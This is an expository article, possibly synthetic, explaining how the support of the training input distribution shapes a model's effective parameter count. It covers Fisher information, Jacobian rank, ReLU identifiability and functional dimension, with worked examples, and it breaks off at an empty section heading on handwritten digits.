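# How the support of the input distribution changes a model's effective complexity

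## Models, parameters and the inputs they are judged on

A parametric model is a function f(x, w) that takes an input x and a list of adjustable numbers w, its parameters, and returns an output. A straight line has two parameters, a slope and an intercept, and a large neural network has billions. The parameter count can be a poor measure of how flexible a model is. Effective complexity refers to measures of how many parameters, or how much flexibility, a model effectively has on given inputs, and it is often well below the parameter count. The gap comes partly from how the model is built and partly from the inputs. If the inputs all lie in a small or thin region, many parameter settings can give the same or nearly the same outputs there, but quite different outputs elsewhere. This matters because people fit models on one set of inputs and then use them on others.

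### Support, density and sample

The inputs x are drawn from the input distribution q(x). In the standard framework, which *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) describes, training changes only the model's distribution of the output y given x, and q(x) does not depend on the parameters w.

The support of q is the set of inputs the distribution can produce; formally, it is the smallest closed set with probability one. A support is thin if it has zero volume in the input space, like a line in a plane or a curved surface in three dimensions. An off-support input is one outside the support of the training distribution.

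The density of q describes how probability is spread within the support. Two distributions can have the same support but very different densities. A Gaussian's support is the whole real line, even though it almost never produces a value ten standard deviations from its mean. Some distributions have a support but no density, such as one that produces −0.1 or 0.1 with equal probability.

In practice q is usually unknown, so practitioners replace it with the empirical distribution of a finite sample x₁, …, xₙ, which puts probability 1/n on each sampled input. The support of the empirical distribution is just these n points, however large the support of q is. Two parameter settings can therefore give the same outputs on the whole sample but different outputs elsewhere on the support of q.

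The training loss is an average over the sample, L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, w)), where ℓ measures how far an output is from its target. The parameters affect this loss only through the n outputs f(xᵢ, w), so two parameter settings that give the same n outputs have the same training loss, for any targets and any ℓ. Likewise, two settings that give the same outputs on the support of q have the same expected loss under q. If f is continuous in x, the inputs on which two settings agree form a closed set. Since the support is the smallest closed set with probability one, two settings that agree with probability one agree at every point of the support.

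Two parameter settings agree exactly on the support if they give identical outputs for every input in it, even if their outputs differ elsewhere. They nearly agree if their outputs on the support differ by less than the noise or a stated tolerance. A free direction is a change of parameters that leaves the outputs on the support unchanged, exactly or within the tolerance.

Training can still favour one of two settings that agree on all the data, because many training procedures add a penalty on the size of the weights, and this penalty depends on w directly. Equal loss also does not imply equal outputs. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), gives the example of a self-supervised loss that depends only on inner products between pairs of outputs. Rotating all the outputs together changes them but leaves the loss unchanged.

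### Changes with no effect anywhere

Some parameter changes do not affect a model's output on any input. For example, a hidden layer of d units contributes Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) to the output, where unit j has incoming weights wⱼ, bias bⱼ and outgoing weight aⱼ, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Reordering the units together with their weights and biases only reorders the terms of this sum, so the output stays the same. There are d! orderings, so ten units with distinct weights give 3,628,800 parameter settings that compute the same function. These settings are separate points in parameter space, so permutation alone does not allow the parameters to vary continuously without changing the function.

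The ReLU function, σ(z) = max(0, z), satisfies σ(αz) = ασ(z) for every positive α, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weight by α leaves the network's function unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes out both this identity and the permutation one. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one independent scaling factor per hidden unit in addition to the d! relabellings, and notes that the scaling fails for sigmoid and tanh units. A tanh unit allows only a sign flip, because tanh is an odd function and reversing the signs of the unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight has no net effect.

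Transformers have much more of this redundancy. In the attention mechanism described in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, the query and key weights of a head enter only through a product, so multiplying one factor by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. With a key dimension of 64, this gives each head 64², or 4,096, free directions, provided the weight matrices have full rank. The named symmetries don't always account for all the redundancy. A single ReLU unit with input weight 0 outputs zero everywhere whether its bias is 0 or −1, but no rescaling or reordering turns one setting into the other.

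All of these changes lower the effective complexity regardless of the data, because the parameter settings they connect give the same output on every input, on or off the support.

### Changes with no effect on the support

The other kind of change depends on where the inputs are. The survey calls this a data-dependent symmetry, a transformation of the parameters that preserves the outputs on a particular batch of data but is not guaranteed to preserve them on any other. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) reports one learned for two sigmoid units and a single fixed input. It changes the incoming weight of one unit and adjusts the outgoing weight of the other to compensate. The affected weights typically moved by about 12%. The 95th-percentile error was about 0.004% of the network's usual output size on the fixed input, and 11%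 on fresh inputs with the same weights.

Someone who looked only at the fixed input couldn't tell this change from a harmless rescaling. The two differ only off the support, where a rescaling is still harmless but a data-dependent change generally isn't.

### The Jacobian and the Fisher information matrix

Finding free directions requires knowing how the outputs respond to small parameter changes. Let g(x) be the gradient of f(x, w) with respect to w, which lists the partial derivatives, one per parameter. A small parameter change δ moves the output at x by approximately g(x)·δ. The Jacobian J has these gradients as its rows, one for each of the n inputs, and one column per parameter. (A model with several outputs has several rows per input.) If Jδ = 0, then δ changes none of the n outputs to first order.

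The rows of the Jacobian depend on the inputs, and for ReLU networks they can change abruptly. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues work through the smallest case, one unit computing max(0, ax + b), in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022). The row is (x, 1) where the unit is on and (0, 0) where it is off. If the unit is off for every input in the batch, the Jacobian is all zeros and small changes to a and b don't change any of the unit's outputs on the batch.

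The Jacobian gives the effect of a change at each input. Whether the effect is large enough to matter requires a yardstick, and the usual one is noise. Suppose that y = f(x, w) + ε, with ε Gaussian with mean zero and variance one. The log-probability of y is then −½(y − f(x, w))² plus a constant, so fitting by least squares is the same as maximising the probability of the data. The gradient of this log-probability with respect to w is (y − f) g(x). The Fisher information matrix is the expected outer product of that gradient with itself,

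F = E[(y − f)² g(x) g(x)ᵀ] = E[g(x) g(x)ᵀ].

The second step holds because (y − f)² is the squared noise, which averages to one under the model. The remaining expectation is over q(x), so the matrix depends on the input distribution. For noise of variance s², the matrix has an extra factor of 1/s².

For any parameter change δ, the number δᵀFδ is the average of (g(x)·δ)² over the inputs, which is the mean squared change in the output to first order. Half of δᵀFδ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the model's predictions before and after the change. If δᵀFδ is zero, moving the parameters in the direction δ leaves the output on these inputs unchanged to first order, and if it is tiny, the output barely changes.

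With a sample in place of q, the matrix becomes JᵀJ/n. According to Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, statisticians tend to call this sample version the "empirical Fisher", while much of machine learning calls it simply the Fisher and reserves "empirical Fisher" for a matrix that also uses the actual training targets. For squared error, that last matrix weights each input's term by its squared residual. If the model fits the training data perfectly, all the residuals are zero and so is the matrix, which would make every direction look free. It is therefore no use for counting parameters. Below, "Fisher matrix" always means E[g(x) g(x)ᵀ], over q or over a sample.

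*Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (Faller and Martin, 2025) uses the stacked Jacobian to choose a small set of parameter combinations for estimating a network's uncertainty. In the experiments, a set whose size was less than 1% of the parameter count could closely reproduce the results of the full calculation on the chosen data.

### One quadratic on three supports

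A model with three parameters is enough to show most of what follows:

f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x².

The model's gradient with respect to its coefficients is g(x) = (1, x, x²), which does not depend on their values, so the first-order statements above are exact for this model. The inputs come from one of three distributions: uniform on [−1, 1], uniform on [−0.1, 0.1], or equal to −0.1 or 0.1 with probability one half each.

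Now raise c₂ by 1 and leave the other two coefficients alone. The output at x rises by x². Substituting the inputs gives:

| Inputs | Largest change on the support | Mean squared change | Change at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 1 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Uniform on [−0.1, 0.1] | 0.01 | 0.00002 | 100 |
| −0.1 or 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |

The change is at most 0.01 on either narrow support, which is a hundredth of the noise, but it is 100 at x = 10.

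The two points do not constrain c₂ at all, even though the mean squared change, the entry of F that belongs to c₂ alone, is five times larger for them than for the narrow interval. That entry is therefore misleading by itself. Both points have x² = 0.01, so raising c₂ by any amount and lowering c₀ by 0.01 times that amount leaves both outputs unchanged. On the narrow interval, adjusting the other coefficients cannot exactly cancel a change in c₂. If c₂ rises by 1, the best adjustment leaves a root-mean-square difference of about 0.003 in the output, which is detectable with enough data. With noise of variance one, the standard error of c₂ falls to 1 after about 11 observations on the wide interval and about 112,500 on the narrow one, but no number of observations at the two points is enough.

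The support alone determines whether two models agree exactly, but the mean squared difference between them also depends on how probability is distributed within the support. Suppose that one input in ten thousand comes from the uniform distribution on [−1, 1] and the rest from the uniform distribution on [−0.1, 0.1]. The support is then the full wide interval, but raising c₂ by 1 produces a mean squared change of only 0.00004. That is twice the change under the narrow uniform distribution and one five-thousandth of the change under the wide one.

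A sample can reintroduce exact freedom, meaning that the coefficients can change without changing any of the model's outputs on that sample. Any two inputs from the wide interval leave some combination of the three coefficients free, just as −0.1 and 0.1 do. Without noise, three distinct inputs fix all three.

Several measures count a model's effective parameters, and they can disagree. On the narrow interval, counting the independent parameter changes that affect the outputs at all gives three, the same as on the wide interval. Using the eigenvalues of F to count only the directions that move the outputs by more than 0.1 (root mean square, per unit of parameter change) gives one. This second count also depends on the choice of units, a weakness of Fisher eigenvalues that Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*. If x is measured in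 tenths and c₁ and c₂ are rescaled to match, the narrow interval has exactly the Fisher matrix that the wide one had, so the count goes from one to three although no prediction has changed. Even very uneven eigenvalues need not mean that some parameters are effectively unused. The standard cosmological model has very uneven eigenvalues, but measurements of the cosmic microwave background are precise enough to determine all its parameters well.

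## Exact agreement on the data: small, thin and finite supports

The quadratic's outputs on the interval [−0.1, 0.1] determine all of its coefficients, but its outputs at the two endpoints alone leave one combination of them undetermined. Two parameter settings w and w′ agree at an input x when the difference D(x) = f(x, w) − f(x, w′) is zero. For the quadratic, D is also a quadratic, so it has at most two zeros unless it is zero everywhere. It can be zero at both −0.1 and 0.1, as x² − 0.01 is, but not on a whole interval.

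The same test works for any model. Restricting the inputs creates new exact agreement when two parameter settings give the same outputs on the whole support but different outputs somewhere else. Whether such a pair exists depends on the support and the functions the model can compute, so the same support can free many parameters in one model and none in another.

### Analytic models on an open region

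A model is analytic if its output is a convergent power series in the inputs and parameters around every point. Polynomials and networks with tanh units are both analytic. The difference D between such a model's outputs at two parameter settings is also analytic in the input x. If D is zero on a small ball in a connected input space, it is zero on the whole space. All its derivatives are zero on the ball, so its power series there has only zero coefficients, and this extends from each point to its neighbours across the whole space.

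A stronger version needs only a set of positive volume instead of a ball. *The probability of entanglement* (2007) gives a short proof in an appendix. Suppose D is nonzero somewhere. Then at any point a, some derivative of D is nonzero, and after rotating the axes we can take it along the first axis. It stays nonzero on a small box around a. On each line through the box parallel to that axis, D is a nonzero analytic function of one variable, so its zeros are isolated points. Every such line therefore meets the zero set in a set of length zero, and integrating over the lines gives volume zero. Mityagin (2015), in *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function*, proves the same result without integration. *Pressure path metrics on parabolic families of polynomials* (2024) points out that his construction also covers the zero set with countably many smooth surfaces, each of lower dimension than the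 space.

If two parameter settings of an analytic model agree on a region of positive volume, they agree on every input. Bounding the inputs therefore doesn't by itself create exact free directions. For example, a tanh network has the same exact free directions on a cube with sides of one millionth as on the whole input space.

For tanh networks with one hidden layer, those directions are also known. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, starts from a 1992 theorem by Sussmann, which says that if no unit is redundant, only sign flips and reorderings of the units preserve the function. Neither gives a free direction. A unit is redundant if its incoming or outgoing weight is zero, or if its incoming weight and bias match those of another unit up to a common sign. If there is a redundant unit, the equivalent parameter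 settings form a connected set, so the parameters can move continuously without changing the function. Both results still hold when the region is smaller.

With a single input variable, agreement on the support can force agreement on the whole line even if the support has length zero. Suppose the support consists of 0 and the points 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which accumulate at 0. The zeros of a nonzero analytic function on the line can't accumulate at any point, so if two parameter settings give analytic functions that agree on this support, the functions agree everywhere.

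### ReLU units that never switch

The ReLU function is zero on half the line and nonzero on the other half, which is exactly what an analytic function can't do. Take

f(x) = relu(x) + v·relu(x − 2)

with inputs from [−1, 1]. The second unit is off throughout, so the output is relu(x) whatever the value of v. At x = 3 the output is 3 + v.

Small changes to the unit's incoming weight and bias also leave the function unchanged on [−1, 1], as in the one-unit example of Grigsby and colleagues. The unit, which practitioners call dead, therefore has three free directions on this interval. On the whole line, when v is nonzero, its only free direction is the rescaling.

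This difference between ReLU and analytic models can be too small to matter in practice. If we replace each ReLU with the softplus function ln(1 + e^(10z))/10, which is analytic and always within 0.07 of the ReLU, v is no longer exactly free. But raising v by 1 changes the output by less than 0.000005 on [−1, 1] and by about 1 at x = 3, so no realistic amount of noisy data from [−1, 1] would be enough to estimate v accurately.

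A unit can also be on for every input in the support. It then outputs w·x + b with no kink, and m such units together contribute

Σ aⱼ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) = (Σ aⱼwⱼ)·x + Σ aⱼbⱼ.

Units that are active on every input in the support affect the output there only through their combined linear map. Ten such units with three inputs and one output have 50 parameters, but the output depends on only four numbers computed from them. If at least one outgoing weight is nonzero, the parameters can move in 46 independent directions without changing the output on the support. Rescaling the units accounts for ten of these directions.

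Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give a minimal example, the function relu(x + a) − a on inputs x ≥ 1. For every positive a, the output on these inputs is x. At x = −5, a = 1 gives −1 and a = 3 gives −3. Even an infinitely long support like this one can therefore leave a undetermined if the kink lies outside it.

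The kink can also lie in a gap in the support. Suppose the inputs come from [−2, −1] and [1, 2], and consider relu(x + t) + relu(−x + t) − t. For every t between −1 and 1, this function equals |x| on both intervals, but at x = 0 it equals |t|. The choice of t therefore changes predictions only between the two intervals, where people would usually call them interpolation.

When the support is bounded, a parameter setting far from the original can agree with it on every input. A setting is identifiable from a set of inputs if every setting that agrees with it there is a reordering and rescaling of it. It is locally identifiable if every nearby setting that agrees with it there is a rescaling of it. According to *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021), the two-unit network |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x) is identifiable from the whole line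 but from no bounded set. The function 2relu(x) − relu(x + R) + R equals |x| for every x ≥ −R and equals R for every x below that, so with a large enough R it agrees with |x| on any given bounded set. Yet the original setting is locally identifiable from a suitable finite set of points.

### When agreement on a region fixes a ReLU network

Each first-layer unit has its kink along the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, and a visible kink determines the unit's weights and bias up to scale. Identifiability proofs for ReLU networks therefore work by finding the kinks.

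Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, show that a network's outputs on a small region can determine its parameters up to reordering and rescaling. They construct such a network for any bounded open region and any single-output architecture with at least two units per hidden layer and no layer wider than the one before. The parameters are determined only among "general" networks, a class that leaves out degenerate cases but includes almost all parameter settings. Inside the region, the constructed network's kinks bend across one another in a pattern that shows which layer each kink came from. The result proves only that such networks exist, so it doesn't apply to an arbitrary trained network.

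Bona-Pellissier and colleagues instead state conditions on a given network and a given set of inputs Ω, typically part of the support. There are four for each hidden layer:

- The layer's weight matrix has full row rank, meaning that no unit's incoming weights are a linear combination of the other units' weights.
- Every unit switches between on and off somewhere in the interior of the set of values that reach the layer from Ω.
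- Wherever a unit switches, the later layers pass the kink on to the output instead of cancelling it.
- The kinks from later layers never fill an entire hyperplane within the region, so nobody can mistake them for kinks of this layer.

If two networks of the same architecture both meet these conditions and agree at every point of Ω, their parameters are the same up to reordering and rescaling, so the networks also agree on every input outside Ω. The proof identifies the first layer from the full hyperplanes among the kinks, removes that layer, and repeats the argument on the remaining network with the image of Ω as the new region.

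The very strong conclusion about inputs outside Ω requires demanding conditions. Ω must have an interior, which rules out finite samples, curves and subspaces. No hidden layer can be wider than the layer before it. The paper shows what can go wrong otherwise with the function relu(2x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(−x₁ − x₂), which has two inputs and three units whose weight vectors sum to zero. Negating all three vectors gives the same function on the whole plane, although the new weights are neither a reordering nor a positive rescaling of the old ones.

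The switching condition gets harder to satisfy with depth. A ReLU layer's outputs are never negative, so every point in the interior of the set of outputs has strictly positive entries. Each unit in the next layer must therefore switch at some input for which all the units in the preceding layer are on, so a single dead unit anywhere in the network breaks the condition.

The theorem also requires both the trained network and the network that defines the true function to meet all four conditions. If the trained network has a unit that never switches within Ω, the theorem implies nothing about how that network behaves outside Ω, even if it matches the true function perfectly on Ω. To use the result as a guarantee, one would need to inspect the trained network's hidden layers as well as its outputs.

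Even so, these conditions cover cases that earlier ones missed. The paper works through a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each that meets these conditions but not those of Phuong and Lampert or of Rolnick and Kording. Rolnick and Kording's method requires knowing the function on the whole input space, and each unit's kink must cross the kinks of all the units in adjacent layers.

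The restriction on width seems to come more from the method of proof than from the networks. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units per hidden layer has an open set of parameter settings that are identifiable from the function on the whole input space. They also show that a network can have superfluous parameters without having superfluous units. They construct an open set of settings in which no smaller sub-architecture could compute the same function, yet the parameters can vary in ways beyond rescaling without changing that function.

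Even when exactly equal outputs determine a network's parameters up to reordering and rescaling, nearly equal outputs don't imply nearly equal parameters. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues recount a counterexample that covers every activation function in practical use and any architecture with at least three units in the first hidden layer. A sequence of networks computes functions that approach zero uniformly, but any parameters that compute those functions grow without bound.

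### Flat thin supports

A nonzero analytic function can be zero everywhere on a set of zero volume. So two tanh networks or two polynomials that agree on a thin support may still differ elsewhere, whereas agreement on an open region would guarantee that they agree everywhere.

Suppose all the inputs lie in a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space. A first-layer unit has pre-activation w·x + b, and adding to w any vector u orthogonal to the subspace leaves this unchanged for every input in the subspace. Each unit has d − k independent directions like this, so m units have m(d − k), whatever the rest of the network does. For example, if the same 100 pixels are zero in every training image, a first layer of 500 units has 50,000 weights that don't affect the network's output on those images. This is one way the rank measured on real images can fall below the parameter count. For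 an input with a component z orthogonal to the subspace, adding u to w changes the pre-activation by u·z.

The flat set doesn't need to pass through the origin, because a change in the bias can cancel the constant offset. Suppose a model receives the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, so that F = 1.8C + 32 on every training input. Raising the weight on F by 1, lowering the weight on C by 1.8 and lowering the bias by 32 leaves the pre-activation unchanged on every training input. If a faulty sensor reports 20°C and 100°F, the same adjustment changes the pre-activation by 100 − 36 − 32 = 32.

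When the inputs lie along a line in a plane, a ReLU unit's kink, which is also a line, generally crosses it at one point. The data determine that point but leave the kink free to rotate around it.

### Curved thin supports

The linear model f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has no free directions when its inputs cover the unit circle in the plane, even though the circle has zero area and an intrinsic dimension of one, meaning that one coordinate is enough to say where a point is on it. The difference between the functions given by two distinct parameter settings is either a nonzero constant or zero only along a straight line. A line meets the circle in at most two points, so the two functions cannot agree on the whole circle. For inputs spread uniformly around the circle, the Fisher matrix is diagonal with entries 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so no direction is weak either.

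Any three points of the circle are enough, since no straight line contains all three. A one-degree arc therefore identifies the model exactly as well as the full circle, although the arc would be much worse with noisy data.

A one-dimensional support can identify every coefficient of a linear model, however many inputs the model has. On the curve (t, t², …, t^d), a linear model with d inputs and a bias becomes a polynomial of degree at most d in t. A nonzero polynomial of this kind has at most d zeros, so the model's values on the curve determine all d + 1 coefficients. The quadratic c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² is the case d = 2, a linear model whose inputs lie on a parabola. The support fails to identify all the coefficients of a linear model with a bias exactly when it lies in a flat set of lower dimension than the input space.

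More flexible models can lose parameters on the circle. The expression x₁² + x₂² − 1 is zero at every point of it, so a model with all six quadratic terms can add any multiple of this expression for free. Adding it once changes the output at (2, 0) by 3. The loss grows with the degree, because the model can also add this expression multiplied by any polynomial that keeps the total degree within the limit:

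| Degree of the polynomial model | Coefficients | Independent coefficients on the circle | Free directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 66 | 21 | 45 |

Low intrinsic dimension therefore frees up parameters only when the model family contains different functions that agree on the particular curve or surface where the data lie. This happens more often in richer families. Knowing that a dataset has intrinsic dimension 20 isn't enough to determine a parameter count.

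Data on a circle again constrains a ReLU unit more than data on a line does. If the unit's kink passes through the inside of the circle, it crosses the circle at two points. Those points determine the kink's line, so it can't rotate without moving at least one crossing. The theorem of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues doesn't extend this to deep networks, because it needs a support with nonempty interior, and a circle, as a curve in the plane, has none.

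### Finite supports

For a model with p parameters and a scalar output, the Jacobian over n input points has rank at most n, so at least p − n independent directions in parameter space leave all the outputs unchanged to first order. A network with a million parameters and 10,000 input points has at least 990,000 such directions. When the input points outnumber the parameters, this bound no longer guarantees that any such directions exist, and whether they do depends on which inputs are used.

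A language model's inputs, for example, are sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the sequences have a maximum length, the set of possible inputs is finite but enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion sequences of length two. The limited number of distinct inputs therefore rarely leaves parameters free to vary. Tokens that never appear in the inputs do so more reliably.

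The model stores a vector for each token, its embedding, and looks it up only when the token appears in the input. If a token never occurs in the support, its embedding is free, so an embedding of length 4,096 gives 4,096 free directions. This is an example of the flat case. If each token is represented as a vector with a 1 in the token's own position and zeros elsewhere, a missing token is a coordinate that is always zero, like a pixel that is always black, and its embedding consists of the first-layer weights attached to that coordinate. Models that learn a separate vector for each position in the sequence also have free directions when positions are missing. If no training sequence has more than 1,000 tokens, the vector for position 1,001 is free.

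The exception is models that also use the embedding table to score candidates for the next token. In these models, the embedding of a token that never occurs still affects the probabilities of all the other tokens, so it cannot be set freely. Real vocabularies contain tokens that are almost absent from the training data.

Grillo and Montúfar note that, even on binary inputs, the number of independent parameter changes is only partly understood for a class of one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with all outgoing weights fixed at one.

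When inputs can be chosen freely, a finite set can be enough to identify a network's parameters locally, up to rescaling. Stock and Gribonval show this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Two hidden units are twins if their incoming weights and biases are proportional, so that their kinks lie on the same hyperplane. If there are no twins and every unit has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, the parameters are locally identifiable from some set of at most (d + 1)(m + 1) inputs, where d is the input dimension and m is the number of hidden units. With ten inputs and 20 hidden units, this is 231 points. A single-output network of that size has 241 parameters, and rescaling accounts for 20 of them, so the bound is close to the minimum of 221 points.

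Global identifiability also requires that, when each unit's outgoing weights are multiplied by its incoming weights, the products don't sum to zero over any group of units. Stock and Gribonval prove that a one-hidden-layer setting is identifiable from some bounded set exactly when it meets this condition and has no twins. Their proof uses one small ball per unit, centred on that unit's kink and away from all the others. Even a large support must straddle every kink, but a tiny one can be enough if it does so, because the balls can be arbitrarily small.

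But the right places depend on the parameters, which someone collecting data doesn't know in advance. In deeper networks, having no twins is also not enough. Stock and Gribonval give an example of a network with two hidden layers and no twins that still has a free direction beyond rescaling.

Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022), in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, give a test for whether a fixed sample is rich enough to determine a network's parameters locally. They hold one outgoing weight per hidden unit fixed, which removes the rescalings. For almost every parameter setting, small changes to the parameters don't switch any unit on or off at the sampled inputs. The outputs then depend linearly on the products of weights along the paths through the network, including paths that start from a bias. As the parameters vary, these products trace out a smooth surface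 in a very high-dimensional space, and the sample's outputs confine them to a flat set. The parameter setting is locally identifiable exactly when the surface and the flat set don't meet at any other nearby point.

Checking that directly would be hard, so the test replaces the surface with its tangent space. This gives a necessary condition and a nearly identical sufficient one. Both depend on the ranks of matrices that can be computed with backpropagation, the standard method of computing a network's gradients. The test doesn't rule out a distant parameter setting with the same outputs on the sample, and in 2023 Bona-Pellissier and colleagues knew of no global result for deep ReLU networks on a finite set of inputs.

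## Functional dimension: counting the parameter changes the inputs reveal

For a finite batch of inputs, the rank of the Jacobian is the number of independent parameter changes that alter the model's outputs. Grigsby and colleagues call this number the batch functional dimension. If a model has p parameters and the rank is r, then p − r independent directions leave every output on the batch unchanged to first order. The full functional dimension is the largest rank that the same parameter setting reaches on any finite batch, so it counts all the independent parameter changes that are detectable on some input.

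For the quadratic, any three distinct inputs give a rank of 3, so the rank is 3 on both [−1, 1] and [−0.1, 0.1]. The rank is 2 when the inputs are only −0.1 and 0.1, however many times each occurs. The full functional dimension is 3 in all three cases, because its definition allows any inputs.

The quadratic has these ranks whatever its coefficients are, but in a ReLU network the rank also depends on the parameters. Grigsby and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden units and a ReLU on its output:

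f(x) = relu(e·relu(ax + b) + h·relu(cx + d) + g).

The model has seven parameters. If d is −1 and the other six are 1, the output is 1 up to x = −1, then rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and with slope 2 after that. Five numbers describe this function and its neighbours: the starting height, the positions of the two kinks and the two slopes, so the functional dimension is 5. If instead c and h are 1 and the other five parameters are −1, the output is 0 up to x = 2 and then rises with slope 1. Only the position of the kink and the slope can vary, so the functional dimension is 2.

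The first of these settings reaches rank 5 only for some batches of inputs. Between −1 and 1 its output is the straight line x + 2, so even a million inputs from that interval give a rank of only 2. Five inputs are enough if one lies below −1, two lie between −1 and 1, and two lie above 1. Grigsby and colleagues call a batch decisive, informally, if it covers enough of the input space to reach the full functional dimension.

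Below −1 both hidden units are off, so every input there has the same row in the Jacobian, with only the entry for g nonzero. Adding more such inputs therefore doesn't raise the rank. A forum post, *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, argues that rows usually become dependent in this way, when the network discards the information that distinguishes its training inputs, most often in early layers or through a ReLU.

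### Upper bounds on the rank

Each hidden ReLU unit has one rescaling that leaves the network's output unchanged on every input, so the functional dimension is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. For the seven-parameter network, this bound is 7 − 2 = 5, which the first setting reaches. Grigsby and colleagues prove that every architecture whose layers get narrower has parameter settings that reach the bound. Grillo and Montúfar extend this result to all deep ReLU architectures of width at least two.

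Many parameter settings of the same architectures fall short, even with unlimited inputs. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, describe a unit in the second or a later hidden layer whose bias and incoming weights are all negative. This unit is dead for every possible input, because the previous layer's outputs are never negative. Small changes to its bias and incoming weights keep them negative, so such settings fill a region of parameter space with positive volume. Some authors use the maximum functional dimension over all parameter settings as a single number for the architecture. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that this number does not account for the possibility that only some settings are relevant to a given learning problem.

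If the network has k outputs, a batch of n inputs limits the rank to nk instead of n. When the rank equals nk, small parameter changes can move the nk outputs in any combination of directions. The gradient of the training loss is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, so a step of plain gradient descent has no component along any direction that leaves the outputs unchanged to first order. Theorists also study training with the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of inner products between these rows. Grigsby and colleagues note that it has the same rank as the Jacobian.

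Rescaling a unit does not change the rank, but *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that it generally changes the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, so counts based on eigenvalues can differ between two settings that a rescaling connects. Two settings that compute the same function can also differ in rank if no rescaling or reordering connects them. For example, v·relu(ax + b) is zero everywhere if v = 0 and a = b = 1, and also if v = 1, a = 0 and b = −1. In the first case, changing v alters the output at every x above −1, so the functional dimension is 1. In the second, the unit is off on any finite batch and stays off after a small enough change to its parameters, so the functional dimension is 0.

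### Activation patterns determine the rank

The activation pattern of a batch records which hidden units are on for which inputs. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that, outside a set of parameter settings with zero volume, this pattern determines the rank. They work through a network with one input, one hidden unit and four parameters, b·relu(ax + c) + d, on the inputs 0, 1 and 2:

| Inputs for which the unit is on | Outputs at 0, 1 and 2 | Rank |
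|---|---|---|
| None | d, d, d | 1 |
| 0 | bc + d, d, d | 2 |
| 2 | d, d, b(2a + c) + d | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | bc + d, b(a + c) + d, d | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | d, b(a + c) + d, b(2a + c) + d | 3 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | bc + d, b(a + c) + d, b(2a + c) + d | 2 |

When the unit is on for all three inputs, the outputs lie on a straight line, which takes only two numbers to describe. The rank reaches its maximum of 3 when the kink falls between two of the inputs and at least two inputs are on the active side.

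The general proof uses the same fact about analytic functions that lets values on a small region determine a polynomial or tanh network everywhere. While the activation pattern stays the same, the outputs are polynomials in the parameters, or analytic functions of them if the last layer applies something like a softmax (which turns scores into probabilities). A Jacobian has rank at least r if some r-by-r submatrix has a nonzero determinant, and these determinants are also analytic in the parameters. If a determinant is nonzero at one parameter setting, it is nonzero at almost every setting with the same pattern, so the Jacobian has the highest rank the pattern allows at almost all of these settings.

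This also makes the first-order count exact. The rank is constant around almost every setting, so the nearby settings that give exactly the same outputs on the batch form a smooth surface of dimension p − r. In the first row of the table, for example, a, b and c can all vary without changing any of the three outputs.

### Random inputs

We can't try every batch of inputs to find a trained network's full functional dimension. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues show that random inputs eventually reach a close variant of it, which leaves out certain exceptional inputs, provided that they are drawn from a distribution with a positive density on the whole input space. Let k* be the size of the smallest batch that reaches the maximum rank. Call a set of inputs with the same activation pattern a region, and let ρ be the probability that a random input falls in the least likely region. With n ≥ 2k*/ρ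 independent random inputs, the probability of falling short of the maximum rank is at most 4/(nρ).

Patterns determine the rank, so random inputs reach the same rank as the best batch once they have landed in the same regions as its k* members. If we wait for these regions one at a time, each new input has a probability of at least ρ of landing in the next one.

For networks of realistic size, ρ can be tiny. If a network has 784 inputs and 30 first-layer units with linearly independent weight vectors, all 2³⁰ on-off patterns of that layer occur somewhere, so the least likely region has a probability below one in a billion. With ten outputs and a maximum rank of 25,630, k* is at least 2,563, and the theorem would require more than five trillion random inputs. It guarantees that random sampling eventually works, but not that a sample of 20,000 is enough. If the measured rank equals the upper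 bound, however, this guarantee is unnecessary because no other batch could give a higher rank.

### Ranks measured on handwritten digits

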